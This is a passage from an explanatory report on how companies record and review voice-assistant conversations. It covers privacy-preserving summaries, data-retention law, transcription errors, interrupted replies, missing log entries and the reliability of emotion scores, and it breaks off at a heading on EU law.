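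| Safety investigator | Full record, after entering a reason | Anything the company has already deleted |
| Outside contractor | Single redacted exchanges from users who have agreed | Earlier turns that explain the exchange |

The engineer loses least from these limits, because they can find most of the timing faults in the earlier examples from the numbers. But to identify premature end-of-turn detection, the engineer has to hear that the user was still talking, so the tool could let them request one recording for one day.

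An access log, which records who opened which conversation and when, helps a company catch staff who look up a former partner or a celebrity. OpenAI's help page says the company monitors and logs all access to users' content and allows it only to people who need it. Such a log deters misuse only if someone checks it, and it can't help when the access is authorised, as it was in Project Lily. Restricting access also leaves a few staff to read the most distressing conversations.

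### Summaries in place of conversations

Companies can also study conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic's system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), uses models to group a large number of conversations and write descriptions of the groups, which staff can then browse.

Suppose the pharmacy ran such a system on 100,000 conversations. A model would first read each one and answer a few set questions, such as what the user wanted. It would be told to leave out names and other identifying details. For the conversation about the white tablets, the answer might be "The user asks whether an accidental double dose is safe." The system can also record simple facts such as the number of turns.

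Next, software converts each answer into an embedding, as WildVis does for its map, and groups similar answers together. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. One group might be titled "Questions about missed or repeated doses".

The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, because a description of three people could identify one of them. Another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information and removes any that fail. The system then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "medication" and move down to repeated doses. Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

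Having models rather than analysts read the conversations protects users better than redaction does, because several steps would have to fail before an analyst saw a name. But the company still has to store the conversations at least until the models have read them, and a hacker or a court could reach the originals.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, applied the same approach to a sensitive question: how often conversations with the chatbot Claude risked "disempowering" people, meaning distorting their beliefs about reality, leading them to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or moving them to act against their own values. Models classified 1.5 million conversations by how serious this potential was, after a first step screened out those where it was hardly relevant, such as technical help. The researchers checked the classifications against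 human labels and used grouped summaries to describe the patterns.

The most common severe type was potential distortion of reality, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. Users tended to give conversations with moderate or severe potential better ratings than usual, so a company that relied on thumbs-down ratings to find this kind of harm would search the wrong conversations. The study is good evidence that a company can measure a rare and very personal problem without having staff read a million chats.

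About 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential for distorting reality. The published totals don't show whether those users came to harm, because the classifier processes a single conversation and has no data on what the person did next. Nor are the totals enough to help any of those users, since someone would have to find the account and read what happened.

The rule that drops small groups also hides a new fault that has affected only three people, although that may be the best time to catch it. Grouping loses exact words and times too, so in the pharmacy's summaries, the user who heard only "That is usually fine" would probably be in the same group as users who heard the full warning. And if a model misunderstands a certain kind of conversation, an analyst who sees only its summaries may have no way to notice. Even a system built to avoid human reading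 therefore needs someone to compare a sample of summaries with the original conversations, ideally from users who have agreed to this.

### Laws that require records and laws that restrict them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Under these rules, the hope that old conversations may be useful one day is a weak reason to store them.

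Companies also have to tell people who will receive their data. Constantin argues that a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, settles this point for Project Lily. The court held that this duty applies when an organisation collects people's data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. If this applies to ChatGPT, removing usernames before contractors read the chats doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors. The case was about an EU banking authority that had passed coded comments to a consultancy, so applying the ruling to chatbots is an inference, though a reasonable one.

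The EU's AI Act limits how far some companies can cut their records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and the organisations that use the systems to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Most chatbots don't count as high-risk, but software that sorts emergency calls does, as does software that infers emotions from people's voices, where the Act permits it. LiveKit's 30-day retention period would be too short for such a system unless the company exported its logs. The Act requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so a company may be able to comply without keeping full transcripts and audio.

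As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the systems mentioned here. A company building such a system should plan to have six months of logs available by then.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without any personal information about users. A counter would be enough for the report. But the law also lets people sue an operator whose violation has injured them, and an operator being sued would want the conversation, the flag and the time of the referral. Bots that only provide customer service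 are exempt, so the law probably wouldn't cover the pharmacy's assistant.

Voice recordings also fall under older wiretapping laws. US federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, while California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation. A company can announce the recording at the start of a call, but someone who enters the caller's room later won't hear the announcement. The supplier of the recording tool can be liable as well. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal judge in California decided in February 2025 that callers could pursue a claim against Google, whose software had processed their calls to other companies. At that stage, the judge considered it enough that Google could allegedly use the calls for its own purposes. A replay tool supplier that is able to train its models on customers' recordings therefore takes on a legal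 risk that a supplier without that ability may avoid.

Court orders can override a company's deletion rules. In May 2025, a judge in the newspapers' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) reports that this duty ended on 26 September 2025, but that the Times still wanted the company to keep a specific set of data from April to September. A user who deleted a chat that June would have been wrong to assume it was gone by August under OpenAI's 30-day rule.

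US companies also have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A company can't produce what it deleted earlier under an ordinary policy, but it risks sanctions if it shortens its retention period after a user's family has complained. It should therefore set the period before any dispute arises. Its replay tool also needs a "legal hold", a setting that exempts particular conversations from automatic deletion, so that one lawsuit doesn't force the company to keep everyone else's conversations.

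## Does a written transcript show what happened in a spoken conversation?

A company that wants to store less about its users may well delete the audio first, because a recording can identify the speaker and takes up far more space than text. Deleting it is safe only if the transcript preserves what a reviewer needs. People who want to keep the audio point out that software wrote the transcript, which can differ from the conversation in several ways. Others reply that text is accurate enough for most reviews and much quicker to work with.

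### Errors in the user's words

The usual measure of speech recognition accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) gives rates of 20–30% for the best systems in 2005. The best system now has a rate of around 2% when people read aloud and 5–12% when they speak spontaneously.

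Voice assistants need recognisers that work live, and these are a little less accurate. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI products, measured error rates from 3.6% for the best live system to 11.9% for the worst. Half the weight in the company's score comes from people reading scripted requests aloud (Artificial Analysis, *AA-WER v2.0*, 2026), so the rates for real callers are probably higher. On recordings of companies' earnings calls, the best live system got 5.3% of words wrong.

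Even the lowest of these rates, 3.6%, would put at least one error in about 31% of ten-word turns if errors were spread evenly at random. The error rate also counts every word equally, however much it matters to the meaning. In the pharmacy user's ten-word question, "i took the white tablets twice today is that ok", replacing "that" with "it" and leaving out "twice" would each count as a 10% error, but only the second would make the transcript show an ordinary dose instead of a double one.

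Speech recognisers often get the words a reviewer most needs wrong. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that errors in shop and phone-service calls were mainly in names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. The system failed even when some callers spelled out their names. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every recogniser wrote names correctly less often than other words in English dictation. Names made up only 183 of 10,776 words, so even the largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, added 0.2 points to the overall error rate. Much of the difference came from messages that were whispered or recorded with a fan running. In quiet recordings, the difference was too small to be certain.

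Medicines may be harder still. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents had to collect details from simulated callers. They succeeded in all three attempts on 46.7% of phone number tasks and 1.7% of medicine tasks. Reviewers blamed the agent for 81 failed calls and attributed 42 of these to transcription. The agents had no list of medicines to check against, though a real pharmacy could provide one.

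A company that has kept the audio can transcribe it again with slower software. On the same recordings that Artificial Analysis used for its live test, the best system of this kind had an error rate of 2.3%. The company should also keep the old transcript, since that is the text the assistant received. If "twice" appears only in the new transcript, the recogniser missed it. If it appears in both, the assistant received the word but did not act on it. Some recognisers send a quick first version of the text and then improve it. For one of them, the error rate fell from 9.6% to 5.3% between the two versions, so a log that keeps only the final text may not show what the assistant acted on.

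### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers sometimes produce text that matches nothing in the recording. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 3,611 short clips from earnings calls with the output of seven recognisers. The recognisers produced such text in 21% to 44% of the clips, depending on the recogniser. The researchers chose clips that the recognisers transcribed very differently from one another, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

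The recognisers most often invented short phrases such as "you", "thank you" and "okay", which fit into almost any conversation, so a reader has little reason to doubt them. On average, a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of its inventions, and "yes" was among the ten for six of the seven recognisers. If the pharmacy assistant asked whether the user took blood thinners and the recogniser invented a "yes", the transcript would contain a false medical history. An invented "yes" would also look like consent if the assistant had asked, "Shall I cancel your order?"

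These errors are hard to find from the text alone. The best existing detector that Barański and colleagues tested used the recogniser's internal state and reached an F1 score of 53%. Two language models scored only 41% and 42%, even though they could compare the output with a correct transcript. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), which uses the same clips, also concludes that features of the text are not enough. A company that deletes its audio therefore probably can't clean up the transcripts later.

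### A check of 100 transcripts

*Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* (Mor Naim, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) uses 22,337 automatic transcripts of therapists talking with clients in 50 mental health and similar programmes in the United States. The researchers had to work without audio. Reviewers read 12 passages from each of 100 randomly chosen transcripts. They found few or no errors in 46 transcripts and clear errors in 36, and couldn't judge the other 18 without a closer look.

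The figure of 36 is a poor estimate for voice assistants. The most common problem, in 42% of the faulty transcripts, was confusion over who was speaking, but an assistant's software can identify its own words. Another 22% were "too short", meaning less than 45 minutes, but nearly every call to a pharmacy would be shorter than that. On the other hand, the reviewers could not catch a wrong word that made sense, because they had nothing to compare it with.

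The researchers also tried automatic checks on length, speaking rate and perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. Of the nine transcripts with more than four words per second, eight were answering machines. One transcript with extremely high perplexity consisted mostly of "Mhm", and another was a rap song. But perplexity was poor at detecting recordings that weren't therapy sessions. At one of the stricter settings, its precision was 63% and its recall was 23%. Asking a language model to classify the transcripts worked better, matching the human raters on 35 of the 44 transcripts where the raters agreed with each other.

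Such checks help remove accidental recordings and gibberish before anyone reads them. None of them would detect that "twice" was missing from the pharmacy question, because the sentence sounds just as natural without it.

### What the user heard of an interrupted reply

Suppose a model writes a 60-word reply with a warning at word 35. At a speaking rate of 2.5 words a second, the warning comes about 14 seconds in. The user interrupts after four seconds, having heard ten words. If the log keeps all 60 words, a reviewer will think the assistant gave the warning and the user ignored it.

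When a user interrupts a voice assistant, the transcript and the model's record of the conversation should both include only the part of the reply that played. Otherwise, the model may later refer to something the user never heard. Speech services have ways to cut the stored reply to match the audio. But they generate audio faster than it plays, so the whole reply may already exist when the user interrupts, and some part of the system has to report how much has played.

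According to OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*, the manual for its live speech models, OpenAI's server tracks playback and automatically removes unplayed audio when the connection uses WebRTC or SIP. WebRTC is a common way of sending live sound from a browser, and SIP connects phone calls. With a WebSocket, a general-purpose connection, the developer's own software plays the sound and has to stop playback, note the position and send the server a command to cut the audio at that point, for example after 1,500 milliseconds.

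In the second case, the server removes the unplayed audio and its text. OpenAI says it deletes the text to keep unheard words out of the model's context. The server doesn't return a shortened transcript, because the model can't align words and sound precisely. The developer's log may already hold the full reply, and it will keep all 60 words unless the developer works out where to cut them.

Developers have complained that the transcript can be trimmed incorrectly after an interruption. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about an earlier model, one developer reported transcripts that included five to ten seconds of speech the user hadn't heard. Another asked the model to count to 50 and interrupted at five, and the model then said it had reached the twenties or thirties. The first developer later found that the problem had become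 smaller. These are anecdotes about old software, but the counting test is an easy way to check a current system.

Other suppliers return more text. According to Deepgram's *Interruption Handling*, its service returns both the words the user heard and the remaining words, but only if the developer's software reports the playback position. ElevenLabs' *Client events* describes a correction message that contains the original reply and the shortened one. Amazon's Nova Sonic sends "speculative" text of its planned speech and then "final" text of what it said, according to AWS's *Handling output events with the bidirectional API*. The current version still does this, according to AWS's *Event flow sequence*. A log that stores the speculative text as the reply would repeat the mistake with the 60 words.

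The cut is often approximate. According to LiveKit's *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, LiveKit estimates where to cut the stored reply and can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English. In the pharmacy log, the reply played for 1.15 seconds. At 2.5 words a second, that is about three words, "That is usually", but the user also heard "fine". Amazon's final text works by the sentence, which may be too coarse here because "That is usually fine, but not with blood thinners" is a single sentence. A log should therefore store the original reply, the shortened reply and the playback position, so that a reviewer can check the cut against the recording.

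Some interruptions add no words to the transcript. LiveKit's *Turns overview* describes cases in which the company's software detects a voice and stops the assistant, but the recogniser finds no speech to transcribe. By default, the assistant waits and then continues from where it stopped. The transcript shows one unbroken reply, even though the user heard it stop and resume.

### Text that the model never used

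In the chain of components described earlier, the language model receives the transcript, so a reviewer can at least see its input. Speech-to-speech models instead take in the sound directly. OpenAI says that a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech for its live models, and that this transcript may differ from the model's interpretation.

When a speech recogniser produces the transcript separately from the model that answers, an error by either one can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a user says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty", but the model interprets the audio as "fifteen" and answers correctly. The transcript then seems to show an assistant that ignored a dangerous dose. If instead the recogniser is right and the model interprets the audio as "fifty", the transcript seems to show bad reasoning, although the model misinterpreted the sound. Playing the audio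 reveals what the user said but not how the model interpreted it. A tool call is often the best evidence of that, because the dose the model sent to the prescription lookup shows which number it was using.

A third component may use yet another transcript. LiveKit's turn detector works on text, so a developer who combines it with a speech-to-speech model must also run a speech recogniser. The log should label each transcript with the component that produced it and the component that used it. Safety flags need the same label, because a classifier that runs on the separate transcript checks words that may differ from the model's interpretation of the audio.

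### Faults in the assistant's voice

The assistant's side of a transcript is often the text the language model sent to be spoken, so it will be correct even if the voice says something else. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports that voice agents mispronounce codes by swapping, dropping or adding characters. If a voice drops a digit from an order number, the user writes down the wrong number, while the transcript shows the right one.

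OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which covers the model's risks and safety tests, describes a fault that a transcript could not have shown. In rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally started speaking in a voice like the user's, and the words gave no sign of the change. OpenAI added a classifier that compared the model's voice with the approved one and ended the conversation if they didn't match.

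A transcript doesn't show whether a speaker's voice changed during a conversation. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), in which Hume AI presents a test of more than 40 voice models, reports that models can sound like different people over the course of a conversation. Hume sells such tests, so it has an interest in finding faults that transcripts miss, but Amazon reports a similar fault in its own product. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* announced in May 2026 that an update had reduced "speaker drift" by 52% and errors in speaking codes, amounts and addresses by 88%, on internal data. Without the original rates, these percentages don't show how common the faults were or still are. Amazon installed the update between 21 and 28 May without requiring any change from its customers, so two calls that week could have used different voices under the same model name. This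 is a good reason to record the date and region of each call.

Software can find some of these faults by comparing the assistant's audio with the intended text. *τ-Elicitation* uses an automatic judge to check for mispronounced, added, missing or clipped words. A simpler check would transcribe the assistant's speech and flag any differences, although the recogniser will also make mistakes with codes and names. Hugging Face's article reports that automatic judges agreed most with trained listeners on questions with a clear answer, such as pronunciation, and least on open-ended ones, such as whether a voice kept the same identity. A person should therefore still listen to a sample of calls.

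### Exchanges missing from the log

A log can also be accurate but incomplete. For *Conversations with Andrea*, Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) placed a talking robot in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days and kept text but no sound or video. The software stored 4,524 visitor requests. It translated all speech into English during transcription, so the log didn't preserve the language visitors had used.

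Someone had to reset the conversation by hand and didn't always do so between visitors, so the researchers couldn't tell where one conversation ended and the next began, and they analysed the requests separately. They started logging interruptions only on the third day. Over the remaining four days, they counted 640 times that someone pressed the microphone button while the robot was talking. They never logged interruptions while it was preparing a reply. They took the 640 interruptions as a sign that the replies could be better, which is plausible, but you can't tell from text whether a visitor was bored or a child was playing with the button.

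The software also failed 113 times. Each time, the robot apologised and asked the visitor to try again, but the log included neither the request nor the reply. The transcripts therefore omitted the exchanges that went most clearly wrong, and someone who read every stored exchange would have overestimated the robot's reliability.

Commercial services can lose exchanges too. Agora's history holds 32 items by default, so it could omit part of a long conversation without any visible sign. Agora sends the total number of turns in a separate message, so a replay tool can compare that total with the number of turns in the history and warn the reviewer if any are missing. A company could detect missing events in its own software by numbering every event in order.

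### Reading compared with listening

A reviewer can find many serious faults, including reasoning errors, by reading a transcript without listening to the call. *τ-Voice* (2026) sorted failed test calls by cause. In one group of 43 failures, reasoning errors were the most common, with 13 cases, and the paper concludes that voice agents struggle with reasoning even when the transcription is accurate. In a second group of 48 failures, from noisy conditions, reasoning and transcription errors each accounted for 16.

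Reading is also faster than listening at normal speed. Speakers in the therapy recordings averaged 2.17 words a second, including silences, so a ten-minute call at that rate has about 1,300 words. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, puts average silent reading in English at 238 words a minute, so reading the transcript would take about five and a half minutes. Playing the call at double speed would take five. Text has a bigger advantage in searching and skimming. A reviewer can find every mention of "blood thinners" in a million transcripts with an ordinary text search, which doesn't work on audio.

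A record of a typed chat needs little more than text with timestamps. The transcript contains the user's own words, so it has no speech recognition errors, but it can omit an uploaded picture or the fact that the user stopped a reply halfway.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on voice assistants that gives the same calls to three groups of reviewers, one with transcripts, one with recordings and one with both, and counts the faults each group finds. Related studies show that the format changes people's judgements, which does not mean it makes them more accurate. In *The Sound of Intellect* (Schroeder and Epley, 2015), people who heard job candidates' pitches rated the candidates as more intelligent and competent than people who read the same words. A quality reviewer might likewise be kinder to a pleasant-sounding assistant.

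Showing a transcript alongside the audio does not always help, because the text can influence what a reviewer hears. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) played people an unclear passage from an emergency call in a murder case. After the researchers suggested that it contained a confession, many listeners heard one they hadn't noticed before. A replay tool that highlights each word of the transcript as the audio plays can influence reviewers in a similar way. If a reviewer suspects a recognition error, the tool should hide the text until they have written down what they hear.

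People can't always make out what was said by listening to a recording. The person who settled disagreements between annotators for Barański and colleagues marked 14% of the examples as inaudible. Transcripts written by people also contain errors. When Artificial Analysis corrected the reference transcripts for its set of earnings calls, the speech recognisers' measured error rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points, which is more than the best system's remaining error rate of 4.1%.

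### Which record to keep for which failure

| Failure | What the transcript suggests | Record that reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives bad advice in clear words | Bad advice | The transcript |
| Recogniser drops "twice" or invents "yes" | The user said something else | The user's audio and the text the assistant received |
| User interrupts before a warning | The user heard the warning | The full reply and the playback position |
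| Speech-to-speech model misunderstands a number | Bad reasoning | The user's audio and the details of tool calls |
| Voice drops a digit or starts to sound like someone else | A correct reply | The assistant's audio, on its own channel |
| Failed request leaves no entry | Nothing went wrong | An event log with numbered entries and errors |

Three of the six failures can be detected only from audio, but a company doesn't have to keep every recording for months. Before a recording is deleted, software can transcribe the user's speech a second time, compare the assistant's speech with its intended text, and store any differences. The company can then delete most recordings and keep those in which the versions disagree on a number, a name, a medicine or a "yes". It should also have people listen to a small random sample before deletion, because two speech recognisers can make the same mistake.

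## Do emotion scores tell a reviewer anything reliable?

Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone of voice. A user who answers "fine" may be relieved, bored or close to tears, and a reviewer with 1,000 calls to check can't listen to them all. Some companies therefore use emotion scores, a model's estimates of how strongly a stretch of speech or text expresses a named emotion. The model may work from the sound of the voice or from the words alone.

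### Scores from the voice

Hume AI stores its emotion scores with each of the user's messages, in a field called "emotion_features". It also sells a service for measuring recordings, which scores short windows of speech using up to 413 labels for expressions, such as amusement, and 190 for vocal qualities, such as monotone, according to Hume's *Expression measurement*.

Hume's guide to its chat records includes sample code for summing up the mood of a session. The code averages each emotion's score over all the user's messages and lists the top three emotions. Suppose a user speaks eight times during a call (the scores are invented):

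| User's turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmness | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Interest | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Confusion | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Distress | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

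The code would label this call calm, interested and confused. Distress ranks fourth, although its score of 0.80 on the sixth turn is the highest in the table. A plot with one point per turn would show a sharp spike there, and a reviewer could click on it to listen to that turn.

Sorting calls by their highest score would put this one at the top, but it would also favour long calls. If the software wrongly gives a high distress score to 2% of calm turns, a calm call with 50 user turns has a 64% chance of containing at least one false high score (1 − 0.98^50).

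### Labels from the words

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 text classifiers from OpenAI, which ran the study with the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. Five broad questions check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and problems with self-esteem. The other 20 are narrower, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the assistant has called the user "sweetie". The software asks a narrow question only if a related broad one got a yes, which saves work because most conversations contain little emotion.

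OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. It compared a random group of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with heavy users, who had each been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. The heavy users triggered the classifiers more often. But even among the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in over half their conversations. An average over all users would hide these few people.

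The labels seem to capture something real. About 400 of the heavy users answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that accompanied this analysis. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

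For a given amount of use, people who used the chatbot with either voice ended the month less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. This advantage shrank as daily use increased. Among people with longer daily use, those using the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those using text.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less, whichever version they had. The trial can't show that heavy use caused this, because participants chose how long to talk. Those who socialised less at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, which is too weak to predict what will happen to any one user. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small overall fall in loneliness may have had another cause, such as the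 season.

The two studies differed on whether voice or text conversations contain more emotional cues. In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between them, text conversations contained the most emotional cues. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. Finding more signs of loneliness in a voice product therefore doesn't show that the product makes people lonely.

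Long conversations cause trouble here too. In the trial, one positive message was enough to label a whole conversation, so longer ones had more chances of a false label. Phang and colleagues propose an adjusted score for a conversation with N messages, m of them positive:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) ÷ C(N, K),

where K is the length of a standard conversation and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. The result is the chance that K messages picked at random include at least one positive. If K is 10, a single positive in a conversation of 100 messages gives a score of 0.10 instead of 1.

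OpenAI validated each classifier on only a small set of internal examples. Phang and colleagues regard the results as statistics about patterns of use, not as precise descriptions of single conversations. A reviewer would need such descriptions, as did Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, when he ran some of the classifiers on the chats of one user, Allan Brooks.

### What tone can add

The classifiers read transcripts even when the conversation was spoken. Companies that sell voice scores argue that the classifiers therefore miss distress that the words don't show. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example from an automated service that phones eye patients for follow-up checks. Two patients answered similar questions with the same words, "Some of the time", but listeners judged only one of them to be frustrated. A classifier that reads only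 those words can't tell the two answers apart.

Hume cites research in which English-speaking listeners in the United States and India distinguished at least 12 shared emotional meanings in tone when the words stayed the same. It suggests several uses for its scores, including monitoring live calls. Using them to review recorded calls is modest and sensible, because a score helps a reviewer find the moment to listen to, and a reviewer who has the audio can reject a wrong score within seconds.

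### Expressions and feelings

Many psychologists doubt that software can work out a person's feelings from their expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they may also smile or laugh when angry, or scowl when confused or concentrating. Expressions also vary between cultures and situations. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies in which people showed the expected face in only about 22% of emotional episodes on average.

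Research on emotion in voices has had similar problems. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) reviews almost three decades of work and concludes that the link between sound and emotional state is "still unclear". An influential 1996 study described the voice of hot anger as high and bright and that of sadness as quiet and thin, but later studies did not agree on such descriptions. In one analysis of 3,000 minutes of speech from around the world, the link between acoustic features and emotions varied between collections of recordings.

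People raise their voices on a bad line as well as in anger, so a high anger score doesn't show that a user is angry. If angry users raise their voices only some of the time, a reviewer can't assume that a user with a low score is content either.

Alan Cowen, who founded Hume, and three colleagues published a reply in the same journal issue as Barrett's review. In *Mapping the Passions*, they argue that the debate has relied too heavily on six basic emotions and a typical face for each. A later paper on Hume's research page describes emotions as blends of more than 20 kinds without sharp boundaries. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* supports this view. Tens of thousands of people in six countries copied facial expressions and reported what these meant to them. Training a model on the results revealed 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings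 were 63% the same across the countries.

This is good evidence against the claim that expressions mean nothing outside one culture. It doesn't show that an expression reveals a feeling, because the participants were imitating faces. *Faking It Isn't Making It* explains that posed expressions can't settle that question because there is no inner emotion to compare with the observer's answer.

Hume states in its documentation that a score reflects how likely an average person would be to describe the expression with that emotion, and that scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". A distress score of 0.80 therefore means that the voice would probably sound distressed to a listener. A reviewer can use the score to decide where to listen, but it isn't enough evidence to record in a user's file that the user was distressed.

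### Unfamiliar speakers and acted speech

Emotion scores are often wrong even as predictions of what listeners would perceive. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared models' scores with experts' ratings of computer-generated voices. The best model's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.42, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Newer models may do better.

High accuracy figures for emotion recognition in research papers often depend on testing the software with voices it was trained on. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), accuracy on one collection of acted speech was 80% when the same people appeared in both the training and test data, but 50% when the test speakers were new. On another collection, it fell from 85% to 71%. The lower figures are more relevant to a pharmacy's phone line, because nearly every caller will be new to the software.

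Callers' speech is also spontaneous. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) found that four of the six most popular collections in the field contain acted emotions, although researchers often use them to develop software for spontaneous speech. In *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017) compared 1,877 clips of acted and spontaneous speech and found that the two differ acoustically. Listeners could recognise specific emotions in spontaneous speech about as well as in acted speech, but only when the emotion was intense. A furious caller may therefore be easier to detect than a mildly worried one.

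None of these tests compares accents within a language. A company with callers from Glasgow and Lagos would have to test its software on human-labelled recordings of its own callers to see whether the software makes more mistakes with one group.

### Frustration on real calls

The follow-up calls to eye patients provide a more realistic test. Michael and colleagues had five audio models judge each of 714 patient turns from 30 calls twice, once from the sound and once from the transcript. Three people labelled the turns from six of the calls, and one person labelled the rest.

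About 59% of patients' turns in the service's calls are one or two words long, compared with 13% of turns in a standard collection of acted speech. The sample contained 39 frustrated one-word turns, and each model caught only three or four of them from the transcript. OpenAI's text classifiers would probably struggle too, because their instructions allow the model to answer "no" when a message is extremely short.

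People could judge the short turns, but unlike the models, they could listen to the surrounding conversation. On the calls with three labellers, all three agreed on 75% of one-word turns and 79% of turns with 11 or more words.

The models benefited less from the sound. When instructed to listen to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 but also wrongly flagged 77 one-word turns, so only 23% of its flags were correct. The researchers had looked for calls likely to contain frustration, so precision on ordinary calls would be lower. With a neutral instruction used for both sound and text, the model caught only 4.

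A newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 4 even when told to listen for delivery, and across all turns it did slightly worse with sound than with text. A supplier that updates its model may therefore make its emotion scores worse without anyone noticing. Software trained on the clinical calls didn't solve the problem either. It found none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls that one person had labelled.

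Sound was more useful for deciding which turns reviewers could skip. Of the turns that both Gemini 2.5 models confidently labelled as not frustrated using the transcript, 13.0% were frustrated. That share was 6.9% when the models used the audio to judge delivery, but they also cleared far fewer turns (333 instead of 578). The calls came from a single service in one language, and the study covered only frustration. Even so, it is better evidence for a company with a voice assistant than any accuracy figure based on acted speech.

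### Models that judge the assistant's tone

Some companies also have audio models judge whether an assistant responded well to the user's mood. In August, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested whether such judges take tone into account (*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*). They recorded the same sentence with two different emotions and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge heard one recording and chose between the two replies. A judge that ignored tone would be right half the time.

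The 11 models chose correctly between 48% and 55% of the time without a hint to pay attention to tone. With a hint, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 65%. When it was given both recordings together and had to match them with the replies, it got 91% right. It could evidently detect the difference in tone, but often failed to use it when judging one recording, which is the task it would have in a monitoring tool.

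People also found single sentences hard, with a median score of 63%. Their median score was 90% on a second test with longer conversations, in which the user became frustrated at a particular point and the right reply depended on what had gone wrong there. No model scored above 55% on that test. Miller and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to judge a change in emotion than one emotion in isolation.

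Most of the speech was synthetic, though a check with human recordings gave similar results. Newer models than the ones tested may judge better. Until a company runs a similar test on its own judge, it should assume that a high empathy score reflects the assistant's words and may not account for how the user sounded.

### Limits in EU law

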